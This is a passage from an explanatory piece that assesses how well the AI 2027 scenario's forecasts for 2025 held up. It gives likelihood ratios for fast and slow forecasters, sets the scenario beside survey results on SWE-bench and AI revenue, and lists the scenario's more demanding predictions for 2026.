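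To estimate roughly how strong the evidence is, suppose a fast forecaster expected progress at 100% of the scenario's pace and a slow one expected 50%, each with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The start dates in the table come from stretching the scenario's timetable to match each pace.

| Average | Pace | Full automation of coding | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest category figure | 58% | April 2028 | 3.9 for the slow forecaster |
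| Headline figure | 65% | December 2027 | 2.2 for the slow forecaster |
| Mean of all predictions | 75% | August 2027 | 1 |
| Median of all predictions | 84% | May 2027 | 2.1 for the fast forecaster |

The same data can favour either forecaster, depending on how the graders average them, and none of the ratios is close to 20:1. The dates also assume a steady pace. The graders expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the date from late 2027 to mid-2028.

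#### Whether the result separates fast and slow forecasters

Someone who expects AGI decades from now need not have expected slow progress in 2025. In the survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, respondents typically forecast a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 81%, and they underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. *AI 2027* also overestimated the benchmark score and slightly underestimated revenue, so these results do little to distinguish its forecasts from other people's.

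The scenario differs from slower forecasts mainly in its claim that AI will greatly speed up AI research. The graders judged this speedup to be behind the predicted pace, so the predictions that matched best, such as revenue, do not support the scenario's central argument. However, the graders had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, partly because a METR trial found that programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project (2026) argues in a reply to readers that lowering the estimate may make the scenario's grade unfairly harsh, since AI's contribution did grow considerably during the year.

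The AI 2027 scenario attracted attention partly because an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo had turned out well, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. That earlier success may partly reflect selection, since many people publish forecasts and readers remember the good ones. Selection is less of a concern for the 2025 predictions, whose results are a new test because Kokotajlo and his co-authors published them after he was already well known.

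The predictions for the end of 2026 are more demanding. They include annualised revenue of $55 billion and a valuation of $2.5 trillion for the leading company, and AI that makes software research 1.9 times as fast. The scenario's original model also implied an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by then, while a newer one implies about a year. Anyone testing the scenario therefore has to say which model they mean. The graders doubted that even these results would allow much confidence about whether the rapid phase will begin in 2027.
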